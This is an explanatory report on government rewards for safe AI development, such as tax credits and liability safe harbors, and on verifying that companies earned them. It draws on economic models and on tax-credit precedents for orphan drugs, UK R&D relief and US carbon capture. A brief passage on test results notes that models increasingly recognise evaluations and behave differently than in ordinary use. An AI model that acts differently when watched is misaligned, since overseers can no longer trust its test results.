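# Rewards for safe AI development and how to verify that they were earned

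## Why reward safe AI development, and what counts as earning the reward

Governments that want companies to build artificial intelligence (AI) more safely can punish unsafe conduct with fines, bans and damages, or reward safe conduct. Rewards include tax credits, preference in government contracts, protection from some lawsuits, and certificates that help a product sell. Regulators have long used such rewards in fields like energy and medicine. Academics, advocacy groups and legislators in the United States now propose them for AI, mainly for the handful of companies that train the most capable "frontier" models. All the proposals require someone to verify that the company did what the reward is for, which is difficult in practice.

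A developer that builds a more capable model collects the revenue, but if the model helps a criminal, fails in thousands of businesses at once or escapes human control, much of the damage falls on people who never dealt with the developer. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the economic case for intervening begins with it. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described an extreme case in which developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI able to automate the whole economy but would face no liability if the same AI led to human extinction.

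AI companies' spending seems to follow the incentive. In *Racing to Safety*, the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) estimate that these companies invest tens to hundreds of times as much in making systems powerful as in making them safe. Competition probably makes this worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed. Past a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that this happens because a catastrophe hits a firm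 whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply, because its costs come early and rivals can copy the results.

The market supplies some safety without outside rewards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. The agencies lose money when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, so they invest in preventing it, and competition generally pushes them to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every customer but the fees it can negotiate return only part of that benefit. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, where the customers' own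 losses would be a much smaller share of the harm.

### Four kinds of reward

A **tax credit** cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on qualifying work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed one for AI safety research that would cover eight areas, including alignment (getting systems to act in line with human values) and data privacy.

A **purchasing preference** gives a seller an advantage when it bids for contracts. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests an "AI Safety Charter" whose members would get priority consideration in federal procurement, along with faster security clearances and access to government datasets for safety research.

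A **liability safe harbor** protects a company from some lawsuits, or makes them harder for plaintiffs to win, if the company meets specified conditions. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, tied this protection to certification by a state-approved private body.

A **certification premium** is the extra price or sales that a product gains from carrying a certificate. It usually depends on customers valuing the certificate. Arbel proposes that the government create the premium by giving a tax credit to people and businesses that subscribe to certified AI services. With a 10% credit, for example, a certified model would cost its users less than an equally priced rival.

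Who bears the cost depends on the reward. Taxpayers fund a tax credit and any extra cost when an agency passes over a cheaper bidder. A safe harbor needs no public money, but injured people who can no longer sue bear their own losses. Customers pay a certification premium, unless the state steps in, as Arbel suggests.

### The case for rewards and the case against

Arbel argues for rewards over mandates partly on political grounds. In April 2026, he wrote that the federal government saw AI as a race with China and had little appetite for prohibitions or prescriptive rules. A tax credit imposes no compliance costs on a company that ignores it, and no senator has to defend restricting American firms. Climate policy offers some support for this argument. *The Law and Economics of Subsidies* (Driesen and Popp, 2025) recounts that economists spent decades recommending a price on carbon emissions,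 but governments were unwilling to set a high one, and in 2022 the United States Congress passed subsidies instead, originally estimated to cost about $370 billion. It adds that a carbon price in one country tempts its rivals to gain an advantage by not having one, whereas a generous subsidy gives them a reason to match it, a difference that is relevant to any race between countries.

Arbel also argues that nobody yet knows what a good mandate would require. Rewards could fund the work of finding out, and courts could later use the practices that emerge as the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence cases. The law professors De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci similarly predicted in 2013 that societies would use rewards more often in more complex situations, which surely include AI development.

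His remaining argument concerns safety culture, meaning what people in an organisation do when no one is watching. Regulators in Washington will never see most of the decisions inside an AI company, so it matters whether the staff who care about safety have influence there, and a reward could give them more. Arbel's example is the American nuclear industry, which set up its own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, before regulators had codified the norms. The example shows that culture can come before rules, but it is weaker evidence that rewards create culture, since the nuclear industry was responding to an accident.

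The drawback of rewards is their cost. Driesen and Popp note that subsidies, unlike a carbon price, use public revenue, and that some of the money goes to people who would have bought the same thing anyway. Payments to these people lack **additionality**, which for AI means safety work that would not have happened without the reward. Tsoy finds a similar trade-off for AI. Fines and audits raise safety investment without additional public funds but lower profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies raise both safety investment and profits at the state's expense.

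Galle (2012) raises a harder objection in *The Tragedy of the Carrots*. He argues that penalties are usually better than rewards, and he rejects the fallback argument that rewards are right when politics blocks everything else. If governments pay whenever an issue is critical and closely contested, those who cause harm have a reason to raise the stakes by causing more of it or withholding something useful. By this logic, an AI company might postpone safety work it could already afford in the hope of getting a subsidy later. Arbel's argument that these measures have "little downside" does not address this risk.

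Firms can decline a reward, whereas a mandate binds them all, and Arbel accepts that positive incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard. That might be tolerable with ordinary products, because the careful firms' customers are still better off. It is much less tolerable if one careless AI developer can cause a catastrophe for everyone. However, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer course leads its competitors to slow down too. A reward with strict checking could help make such a commitment believable.

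In the same model, giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of general AI closer. It also reduces the risk of disaster when few firms are racing, but increases it when many are. A company that collects a safety reward without doing the work has simply received extra resources. In a crowded race, a faked claim that gets past lax checking could therefore make disaster more likely as well as waste public money.

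### What the reward pays for

A reward for safety has to be based on a **proxy**, something measurable that stands in for safety, because no instrument measures safety directly. The main candidates are money spent, procedures followed, test results and real-world outcomes.

Spending is the easiest to check because an accountant can go through payroll and invoices without knowing much about AI. But money can go to research that leads nowhere, and a company can report existing or unrelated spending as the kind that earns the reward, which is called **relabelling**. For example, ARI's eight areas include protection against unauthorised access, which any company with a valuable model would already be buying.

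A procedure takes a little more effort to confirm. Suppose the reward requires that people attack a system before release to find its flaws, which is called red-teaming. An auditor can check that this happened by reading the red-teaming report and interviewing the team. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, red-teaming results depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model has. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with searches of different quality.

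Test results are more direct evidence of safety than a company's actions, because they concern how the model behaves. Checking them requires access to the model, technical staff and a useful test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as uneven in quality and poor at capturing risks from new uses. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it than in ordinary use, a problem known as **evaluation awareness**. Arbel adds that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a company might earn the reward just by building a more capable model.

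The public ultimately cares about outcomes, such as accidents and injuries. Counting small and frequent harms can be inexpensive and informative, but a count of rare disasters is almost useless as a basis for payment. A careless developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 99% chance of finishing the year with a clean record, just like a careful developer. If the catastrophe does happen, **clawback**, the recovery of a reward that the company turns out not to have earned, will not repair much of the damage.

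For the gravest risks, the proxies that are easy to check, such as spending and procedures, are weak evidence of safety. Companies keep records of both at the time, whether or not the safety work achieves anything, and it is much harder to check whether it did.

Paying for the measurable part of a job can also damage the rest of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the test covers. The paper's formal example is a home contractor who divides his hours between a task that can be measured, such as finishing on time, and one that can't, such as attention to detail. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the unmeasurable task is neglected, but any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to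 spend all his hours on punctuality. The best contract of this type therefore pays a flat fee and no bonus.

The proof relies on a contractor who will do a fair amount of work for a flat fee and is content to divide it as the homeowner asks. AI companies probably do not resemble that contractor. Some of their staff would study safety unprompted, but the market already pays a very large bonus for capability, so a company that gets no reward for safety will not divide its attention evenly. For such cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting the competing activity or weakening its rewards, which favours mandates. They also allow that measured and unmeasured work may support each other. If building a good safety test makes it easier to look for failures that no test covers, a reward for the test does more good than harm.

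### When faking pays

**Gaming** means meeting the terms of a reward without delivering what the reward was meant to achieve. Whether gaming is worthwhile depends on the chance of detection and on what happens afterwards. A small model can express this relation exactly. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual programme.

Let R be the reward, c the cost of doing the real work, and f the cost of faking it convincingly. Let q be the chance that the authorities catch a fake, and P the penalty they then impose on top of repayment. A company that cares only about expected money gains R − c from real work. From faking it expects (1 − q)R − qP − f. Real work is at least as attractive as faking when

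q(R + P) ≥ c − f.

The left side is what a faker expects to lose through detection, and the right side is what faking saves. Suppose R = 30, c = 25 and f = 5, all in millions of dollars. Real work then earns a profit of 5, and faking saves 20. If the authorities catch one fake in ten, the penalty must be at least 170, nearly six times the reward. If they catch half, a penalty of 10 is enough. With a one-in-ten chance of detection and no penalty beyond repayment, a company that fakes the work earns 22 on average, compared with 5 for an honest company.

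Arbel thinks it would be irrational for AI companies to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, partly because of the damage to their reputation. In the model, that damage is part of the penalty P. It may well be large, but a company suffers it only if the scheme is detected, so a low probability of detection q reduces the expected damage, as it does for every other penalty.

The condition also does not ensure that the reward leads to additional work. A company that would have done the work anyway passes every check honestly and, with no extra cost to cover, keeps the full 30, though the public gets nothing new.

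Raising q costs money, so one option is to check rarely and punish heavily. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, gave this idea a formal basis. In his model, one party knows a fact, such as how much a firm has earned, and the other can learn it only through a costly audit. If the rules about when to audit are fixed, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, in which the firm pays a set sum and is audited only if it reports that it cannot pay. Townsend then showed that random audits can do better, because the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest while fewer audits use fewer resources. If the loss to a cheat can be made severe enough, audits can be very rare.

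Townsend assumed, however, that every audit reveals the truth. An auditor of AI safety cannot count on that. The q in the model above is the chance that an audit happens multiplied by the chance that the audit recognises a fake. If auditors can recognise only one fake in ten, auditing every claimant still leaves q at 0.1 and the necessary penalty at 170.

Errors in the other direction hurt honest companies. If the auditor wrongly rejects 20% of honest claims, the expected reward for real work falls from 30 to 24, which is below its cost of 25, so honest companies stay out. This assumes that a rejected company only loses the reward. If the authorities also impose the penalty of 170, an honest company's expected loss rises from 1 to 35. Heavy penalties therefore risk deterring honest companies when audits are unreliable.

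Fakers may find the programme as attractive as before. With a detection rate of one half and a penalty of 10, they still expect to make 5. A penalty above 20 would drive them away too, but then nobody would apply. To bring the honest companies back, the programme needs a larger reward or an auditor who rejects fewer of them by mistake.

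## Tax credits for AI safety research: two US proposals

A tax credit rewards spending, the proxy that is easiest to check. Two detailed proposals would create a credit for AI safety research in the United States. The first is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo from March 2025. The second is the 2026 law review article in which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimated how far spending on capability exceeds spending on safety.

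Neither proposal is law. According to Axios, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbied Republicans to include its credit in the 2025 reconciliation bill, a budget package that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress passed the package that July without the credit. In September, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked forecasters whether the United States or the United Kingdom would enact a tax incentive tied to independent AI security audits before 2029. According to its background note, no legislation of this kind had moved past the proposal stage, though a bill could have been introduced and not taken up. Arbel was still arguing for a credit in April 2026.

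### ARI's credit and its cliff

ARI proposes a 25% credit for spending in its eight research areas. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year and publish the findings, with sensitive details redacted. The developer would also have to maintain a public framework for how it assesses risks, secures its models and responds to incidents. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit with advice from technical agencies, and it would expire after ten years.

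In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an explainer for ARI, Haykel gives the example of a fictional developer with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying spending. Haykel calls a quarter of that spending, $10 million, the "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income, which would make it a deduction, not a credit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, exempting $10 million of income saves $2.1 million, while a $10 million credit would cut the tax bill by the full amount.

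The wording may be a slip, since ARI calls the measure a credit everywhere else, but the difference is large. A saving of $2.1 million is about 5 cents per dollar of research. The general credit for research and development (R&D) already gives companies more, about 8 cents on an extra dollar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026).

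The requirement to exceed the previous year's spending causes a different problem. ARI intends it to reward new research rather than existing budgets, but Haykel's example applies the 25% credit to all $40 million. If the developer spent $39.5 million both last year and this year, it would get nothing. Relabelling $500,000 of other costs as safety research would raise this year's total to $40 million and earn it $10 million, and relabelling a single dollar would earn it almost as much.

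Without cheating, the developer could spend another $500,000 on real research and still come out $9.5 million ahead. Relabelling saves it only that $500,000, so a 5% chance of losing the $10 million is enough to make the real work equally attractive. The cliff's bigger problem is therefore poor additionality rather than fraud, because the public pays $20 for each new dollar of research.

A credit on the increase alone would pay $125,000 in this example. That removes the cliff, but it weakens the incentive if each year's spending becomes the baseline for the next. An extra dollar this year would earn 25 cents now and reduce next year's credit by 25 cents, so the developer would gain little more than the use of the money for a year. The developer might also bunch its spending into alternate years. One that alternates between $80 million and nothing would collect $20 million every second year,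 while one that spends a steady $40 million would collect nothing. A safety team could not work on that schedule, but a finance department could move some invoices from one year to another.

Congress has struggled since 1981 to target the general R&D credit at additional research. The regular version nominally pays 20% of research spending above a base linked to the company's past. But the base must be at least half of current spending, and this minimum sets the base for nearly every company, so in effect they receive 10% of all their research spending. A simpler alternative pays 14% of spending above half the average of the previous three years. Because research today raises the base for the next three years, this credit is really worth about 8%. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the current design is no better at targeting additional research than a flat credit would be.

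A flat credit of 25% would probably be better than ARI's cliff. By various estimates, companies raise R&D spending by 1% to 4% for each 1% fall in its cost. If safety research responds similarly, the developer in the example would raise its spending from $40 million to between $50 million and $80 million. The credit would cost $12.5 million at the low end, or $1.25 of public money per new dollar of research, and $20 million at the high end, or 50 cents per new dollar. Even if safety spending doubled, it would still be far below capability spending.

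ARI's remaining conditions are easy to verify but may not change much. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had public frameworks. The publication requirement is more useful because it lets outsiders see what the money bought and spreads results that a company might otherwise keep from its rivals. But it is much easier for outsiders to confirm that a paper exists than that the research cost $5 million. Some of the most valuable security research is also too sensitive to publish in full.

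### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's credit

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for safety research, a credit for buyers of secure AI products, and a mechanism that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. An earlier version, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, also included escalating tax penalties for developers that break safety standards. Penalties would reach companies that never claim the credit, but would lack the political advantage that Arbel sees in rewards.

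Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the earlier version, lists the spending that the credit would reward: training staff in secure design, alignment research, testing against attacks, and interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers). The two professors would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor can verify and refine them later, because they argue that waiting for perfect measures favours capability over safety. They concede that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge the claims. Arbel says they would address this through attestation and audit, in which one party vouches for the nature of the work and another can check it.

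The recapture mechanism would work differently from an ordinary tax audit, which checks whether a company did the research it claimed. Recapture, as Narotzki describes it, applies when a company's AI causes a significant safety failure after the company has received the credit. A developer might therefore lose its credit after an accident even if its research was excellent. If no such failure occurred, recapture wouldn't affect a developer that had claimed the credit entirely for other work relabelled as safety research.

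Like any payment based on outcomes, recapture would work better for frequent failures than for catastrophes. It would also give companies a reason not to disclose serious flaws they find in their own products, so it would need an exemption for failures they report promptly.

### What the orphan drug credit achieved

The model for this credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which covers treatments for diseases with fewer than 200,000 American patients. Companies had neglected these diseases because the markets were small. The Act gave developers a tax credit for clinical testing, which was originally 50% of the cost and has been 25% since 2018. It also gave them seven years of protection from competitors selling the same drug for the same disease.

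Arbel argues that drug companies had plenty of money and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He thinks AI developers are in the same position. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but by his account the team got only 1% to 2%. A credit might help the people inside a company who argue for keeping such a promise.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved more than 700 orphan drugs under the Act, according to Orr (2023), although only about 5% of rare diseases have an approved treatment. The number of approvals doesn't measure the tax credit's contribution, because companies also received market protection. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, adds that companies would have developed some of the drugs anyway and that others weren't new.

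*Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Yin, 2008) provides better evidence, tracking new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases. After the Act, trials rose significantly and stayed higher for the more common of these diseases, but the effect was more limited for the rarest. The incentives worked best where companies could already expect some revenue from a drug. If AI follows the same pattern, a credit would mostly expand research that is already close to profitable, such as making chatbots more reliable. It would do less for research on catastrophic risks, where the case for public money is strongest.

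Drug companies also learned to exploit the Act. KFF Health News' *The Orphan Drug Machine* found that more than 70 of the roughly 450 orphan drugs then on the market had first been approved for common conditions, including the cholesterol drug Crestor and the arthritis drug Humira. Companies can also divide a common disease into subgroups until one is small enough to qualify, which critics call salami slicing. Many orphan drugs are now very lucrative. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) identifies the prices companies can profitably charge for new orphan drugs as the most prominent change in the market. The law professor Sean Tu found that orphan drugs earn almost as much as mainstream ones, according to Medical Xpress' *Research shows how much pharmaceutical companies are capitalizing on rare drug incentives* (2023).

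Eyal-Cohen evidently knows about this problem. Her CV, now under the name Eyal (2026), lists a paper in progress with Tu called "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall". One Percent Steps' *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (2021) proposes to keep the tax credit, drop the market protection, and recover the credit from any drug that earns enough to suggest that its maker would have developed it anyway. In Japan's version of this, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, companies pay a tax on orphan drugs that earn more than 100 million yen a year until they have repaid their subsidies.

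A test based on earnings works for drugs because each drug has its own sales figures. An AI developer's revenue comes from the whole model, with no separate figure for safety research, so high earnings don't show whether the developer would have paid for a particular safety project without help.

An AI credit would also start from a weaker position than the orphan drug credit, with vaguer definitions and no equivalent of the FDA. The FDA decides whether a drug qualifies as an orphan before the company can claim the credit, patients can be counted, and clinical trials lead to a yes-or-no decision on approval. Companies still exploited the Act, mostly through real research that met its definition but not its purpose.

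### How much relabelling to expect

Arbel thinks the most serious objection to a tax credit is that safety work is hard to tell from capability work. He replies that elaborate schemes to divert the money would be irrational, partly because, he claims, AI companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability.

Relabelling, however, takes only some paperwork. Suppose a developer classifies $40 million of ordinary research as safety research and receives a true 25% credit on all of it, or $10 million. If the IRS catches the error, the developer repays the $10 million plus, typically, a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or $2 million. Relabelling is therefore profitable on average unless the chance of detection exceeds 83%. If the IRS can prove fraud, the penalty is 75%, but the break-even chance of detection is still 57%.

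Damage to the company's reputation could deter relabelling. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a loss of $90 million would be enough, and a public scandal could easily cost a leading AI developer that much. Arbel is therefore probably right about crude fraud. But US tax returns are confidential, and a dispute over whether a project counted as alignment research would probably look to the public like an ordinary tax dispute.

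Companies relabel other spending as R&D when the reward is large enough. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a Chinese programme that gave companies a much lower tax rate if their R&D exceeded a set share of sales. Many companies reported R&D just above the threshold. Other administrative costs fell abruptly at the same point, which suggests that companies had reclassified them as R&D. The economists estimated that relabelled spending made up 24.2% of reported R&D.

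They found that some of the additional research was real, and their simulations favoured a threshold over an ordinary tax credit where relabelling is common. These findings don't justify ARI's cliff, because the Chinese threshold was a fixed share of sales, and some companies had to expand their research substantially to reach it. ARI's threshold is the company's own research spending from the year before, which takes almost no effort to pass.

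British evidence shows how hard it is to measure error and fraud in R&D tax relief. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, first estimated that they accounted for 3.6% of the relief in 2020–21. It then inspected a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized businesses in detail. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reported that the estimate rose to 16.7% and that about half of the claims broke the rules in some way. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) gives the figures for the next two years, and ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26*, a summary by a tax adviser, gives the latest.

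| Tax year | Error and fraud as a share of R&D relief | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21, first estimate | 3.6% | £336 million |
| 2020–21, after random checks | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |

Most of the incorrect claims did not look like deliberate schemes. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the claims it checked, according to TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme*. But *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud* reports that HMRC rejected almost a third of one sample outright because the companies had done no qualifying research, and that claims prepared with a specialist adviser were slightly worse than the rest. A credit can lose a lot of money to optimism, carelessness and bad advice, even without the elaborate schemes Arbel describes.

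The improvement since 2021–22 suggests that enforcement helps. HMRC doubled its compliance staff for R&D relief, set up an anti-abuse unit and made companies supply more information with their claims. It projects an error and fraud rate of about 5.3% for the two most recent years. Even so, the National Audit Office qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts for 2025–26, partly because error and fraud in the relief were still material.

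Arbel could fairly point out that frontier developers are not small businesses. In 2023–24, the rate was 11.1% in the scheme for smaller companies but only 3.2% in the scheme that large companies mainly used. However, British inspectors check whether a company did research at all, a test that a frontier AI developer would easily pass. A safety credit depends on what kind of research the company did, which is much harder to determine.

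### Research that serves both safety and capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the best example of the problem. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, which is alignment research by almost any definition. It also made chatbots much better products. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

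Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training of this kind, which makes its model both more helpful and less likely to assist criminals. If all of it counts as safety research, a 25% credit pays $25 million. If half counts, the credit pays $12.5 million, and if the law excludes anything with a commercial use, it pays nothing. An accountant can confirm the $100 million from invoices, but they don't show how to divide it between safety research and commercial development. A rule based on the project's main purpose would depend largely on how the developer describes that purpose.

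Some of ARI's eight areas make this harder. "Human-AI collaboration", for example, could include much of the ordinary work of designing a chatbot people like to use. Interpretability research may reveal hidden dangers in a model, but it may also help engineers learn why the model performs badly.

Test scores don't settle the matter either. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) used general tests to give each of many models a single capability score, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety results closely followed capability, but others did not, which suggests that a credit could favour work on problems that greater capability alone does not solve. But the models in that study are now old, and officials would have to repeat the comparison as new models and benchmarks appear.

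Computing power raises the same question on a larger scale, because the same chips can run safety experiments and train products. The general R&D credit covers some payments for the use of computers, and this is already a source of dispute. Treasury rules require someone else to own and operate the computer, so that a company can't claim a credit for renting its own machines back to itself. OpenAI wants the rules to accommodate the way AI companies reserve capacity in outside data centres. *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, a Bloomberg Tax commentary, supports this request. Any safety credit that covers computing would need a rule on ownership and a record of what each job was for.

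A narrower credit would avoid some of these problems. It could cover payments to universities for safety research, or to outside teams that test models for dangerous behaviour before release. These payments leave a contract and an invoice, and the recipient can confirm what work was done. The work is also less likely to improve the product, so the developer is less likely to have paid for it anyway. But much of the most important safety research requires close access to unreleased models, and a credit limited to outside work would not cover the research a developer's own staff do with them.

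Even when a claim is honest, the developer can spend the money from the credit on anything. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and two co-authors, 2023) models competing AI developers and finds that subsidising one of them often improves overall safety if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often reduce safety if it is only somewhat more so. The modelled subsidies lower a developer's costs in general, whereas a safety credit lowers the cost of safety work. The result therefore applies most directly when the credit pays for other work relabelled as safety work, or for safety work that the developer would have done anyway.

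### Developers that owe no tax

An ordinary tax credit can only reduce a tax bill. OpenAI has been losing billions of dollars a year, and a company without taxable profits owes no federal corporate income tax. Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes large profits from advertising and could use the credit immediately. The reward would therefore depend on what else a company sells as well as on how much safety research it does.

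A developer with losses could save the credit for later. The general R&D credit can be carried forward for up to 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service, but waiting makes it less valuable. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $10 million credit that a company cannot use for ten years is worth about $3.9 million today. Start-ups can already set some R&D credit against payroll taxes, but only up to $500,000 a year and only if they have no more than $5 million in annual receipts, so frontier developers would not qualify.

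Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable. With a refundable credit, the Treasury pays the company in cash for whatever it can't use against its tax bill. With a transferable credit, the company can sell it to another company that owes tax. Either would give a loss-making developer a reason to take part. Both also make weak checking more expensive for the Treasury, as improper claims of other refundable and transferable credits have shown. Without either feature, a false claim by a company with no tax bill would cost the Treasury nothing until the company became profitable. With a refundable credit, the Treasury pays at once and may be unable to recover the money if the company later fails.

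## The US carbon capture tax credit

The United States already has a carbon capture tax credit that companies can sell or take as cash, and officials have struggled to verify claims for it. Section 45Q of the tax code gives the credit to companies that capture carbon dioxide from industrial plants, power stations or the open air, then bury it or put it into products. Congress created it in 2008 and has expanded it several times. The fullest account of the credit is *Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (August 2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The country had 33 carbon capture facilities operating in March 2026.

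The proposed AI credits would reward spending, but 45Q pays for each tonne of carbon captured, so a company whose equipment doesn't work gets nothing. If the company meets conditions on wages and apprenticeships, a new facility generally earns $85 for each tonne it captures from an industrial source and $180 for each tonne it takes from the air, for 12 years. Equipment installed before February 2018 earns $20 a tonne for carbon that the company only stores and $10 for carbon that it uses to extract oil or turns into products, according to the IRS's *Safe Harbor for the Credit for Carbon Oxide Sequestration under Section 45Q*. Most new facilities must capture at least 12,500 tonnes a year to qualify, roughly what 2,700 cars emit.

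A tonne of carbon is much easier to define than a dollar of safety research, but nobody can see whether it stays underground. The credit therefore relies on a monitoring, reporting and verification plan, which the operator writes for each storage site and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves. The plan describes how the operator will measure the carbon and detect and deal with leaks. Each year the operator also reports how much carbon it has stored, using a mass balance: the amount injected minus whatever leaked or came back up. The EPA verifies these reports and publishes the figures that aren't confidential.

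Oil producers are the most common users of captured carbon. They inject it into a reservoir to dislodge oil, separate out the carbon that comes up with the oil, and inject it again. Over time, more of it stays underground.

### Claims without an approved plan

In November 2019, Senator Robert Menendez asked why the amount of carbon for which companies had claimed credits didn't match the amount reported to the EPA. J. Russell George, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, replied in an April 2020 letter, which appears in Tax Notes' *TIGTA Says Numerous Improper Carbon Oxide Credits Claimed* (2020). George found that 672 taxpayers had claimed just over $1 billion for the years 2010 to 2019, and that ten of them accounted for 99.9% of the money. These ten had claimed $893,935,025, or 87% of the total, without having an approved plan at the time.

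The ten taxpayers claimed the credit without a plan in 25 filings, each covering one taxpayer and one tax period. The IRS later examined 17 of these filings and disallowed the credit in full in 14, for a total of about $531 million, or 59% of the money claimed without a plan.

This is a high detection rate for a tax agency, but it may still have been too low to deter anyone. Suppose a company claimed $100 million without a plan and faced a 59% chance of losing the credit and paying the usual 20% penalty. On average, it would keep $41 million and pay about $12 million in penalties, for a gain of $29 million before interest and legal costs. The final detection rate may have been higher, since three taxpayers still had open audits in February 2020.

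The EPA posted every approved plan on its website, so an official with no engineering knowledge could have found the missing plans by checking ten names there. But no rule or agreement required the IRS to tell the EPA about the credits companies claimed, and neither the IRS manual nor the tax form's instructions told examiners to consult the EPA. George wrote that verifying every claimant would take a special campaign, but checking those ten would have covered nearly all the money, because the other 662 had claimed only about $1,500 each over the decade.

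Most of the disputed carbon probably went into oil fields, because GAO reports that American projects that store carbon without producing oil emerged only in 2017. Producers had a commercial reason to inject it, and some of it would have stayed there, but the companies had no approved way of showing how much. The lack of a plan therefore does not prove that the carbon escaped or that a company made it up. Oil companies were already injecting carbon for commercial reasons before the credit existed, which raises doubts about how much of the activity the credit caused. Congress has never given any agency the job of finding out.

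The government has since changed both the requirements for the credit and how it checks them. Companies that store carbon must now attach the approved plan to their tax return or give a link to it on the EPA's website. This takes an honest company almost no effort and lets the IRS spot a missing plan without an audit. Since 2021, oil producers have also been able to follow an international standard instead of the EPA's process, with an independent engineer or geologist certifying the results. Some companies that would have broken the old rule can therefore comply with the new one without an EPA plan.

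### Approval before payment

In 2018, Congress extended the credit to companies that turn captured carbon into products such as concrete, plastics and fuel. The amount of carbon that deserves a reward is harder to determine for these products, because concrete holds its carbon permanently, while fuel releases it when burned and helps the climate only if it replaces a dirtier fuel. The company must therefore prepare a lifecycle analysis comparing the emissions from its process with those from the usual American way of making the same product. This gives a displacement factor, the share of the captured carbon that earns the credit.

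GAO gives the example of a facility that captures 12,500 tonnes in a year and has a displacement factor of 0.4. At the $85 rate, its credit is

12,500 × 0.4 × $85 = $425,000.

A factor of 0.5 would add $106,250 without any change at the plant. A company therefore has a strong incentive to pick a comparison that makes its process look clean, and an official needs technical knowledge to notice that it has done so.

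This time the Treasury required approval in advance. A company sends its analysis to the IRS and the Department of Energy. The department's specialists review the method and advise the IRS whether to accept it. The IRS has always followed their advice. It prefers to correct mistakes at this stage because they are harder to correct in an audit.

The process has been slow, and the IRS has rejected many requests. Between 2021 and January 2026, it received 54 original requests and 45 resubmissions. Of the 54, it had approved 26 and rejected 22, and 6 were pending. Common faults included an unsuitable comparison product, mathematical errors and poorly documented data. These are real defects, so the rejected requests may not have deserved approval. But the 45 resubmissions suggest that many companies couldn't tell in advance what the reviewers would accept.

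Some of the delay seems unnecessary. A company must supply operating data from the day it starts using carbon until the end of its tax year. If the tax year ends in December, a plant that opens on 1 February must collect 11 months of data, while one that opens on 1 November needs only two. Reviewers would not accept a request from the first plant in April, even though it would by then have the two months of data they accept from the second. GAO asked the agencies why and received no clear explanation. The IRS later replied that no single minimum period would suit every industry because some plants, such as those that use farm products, vary with the seasons, but the existing rule doesn't allow for seasons either.

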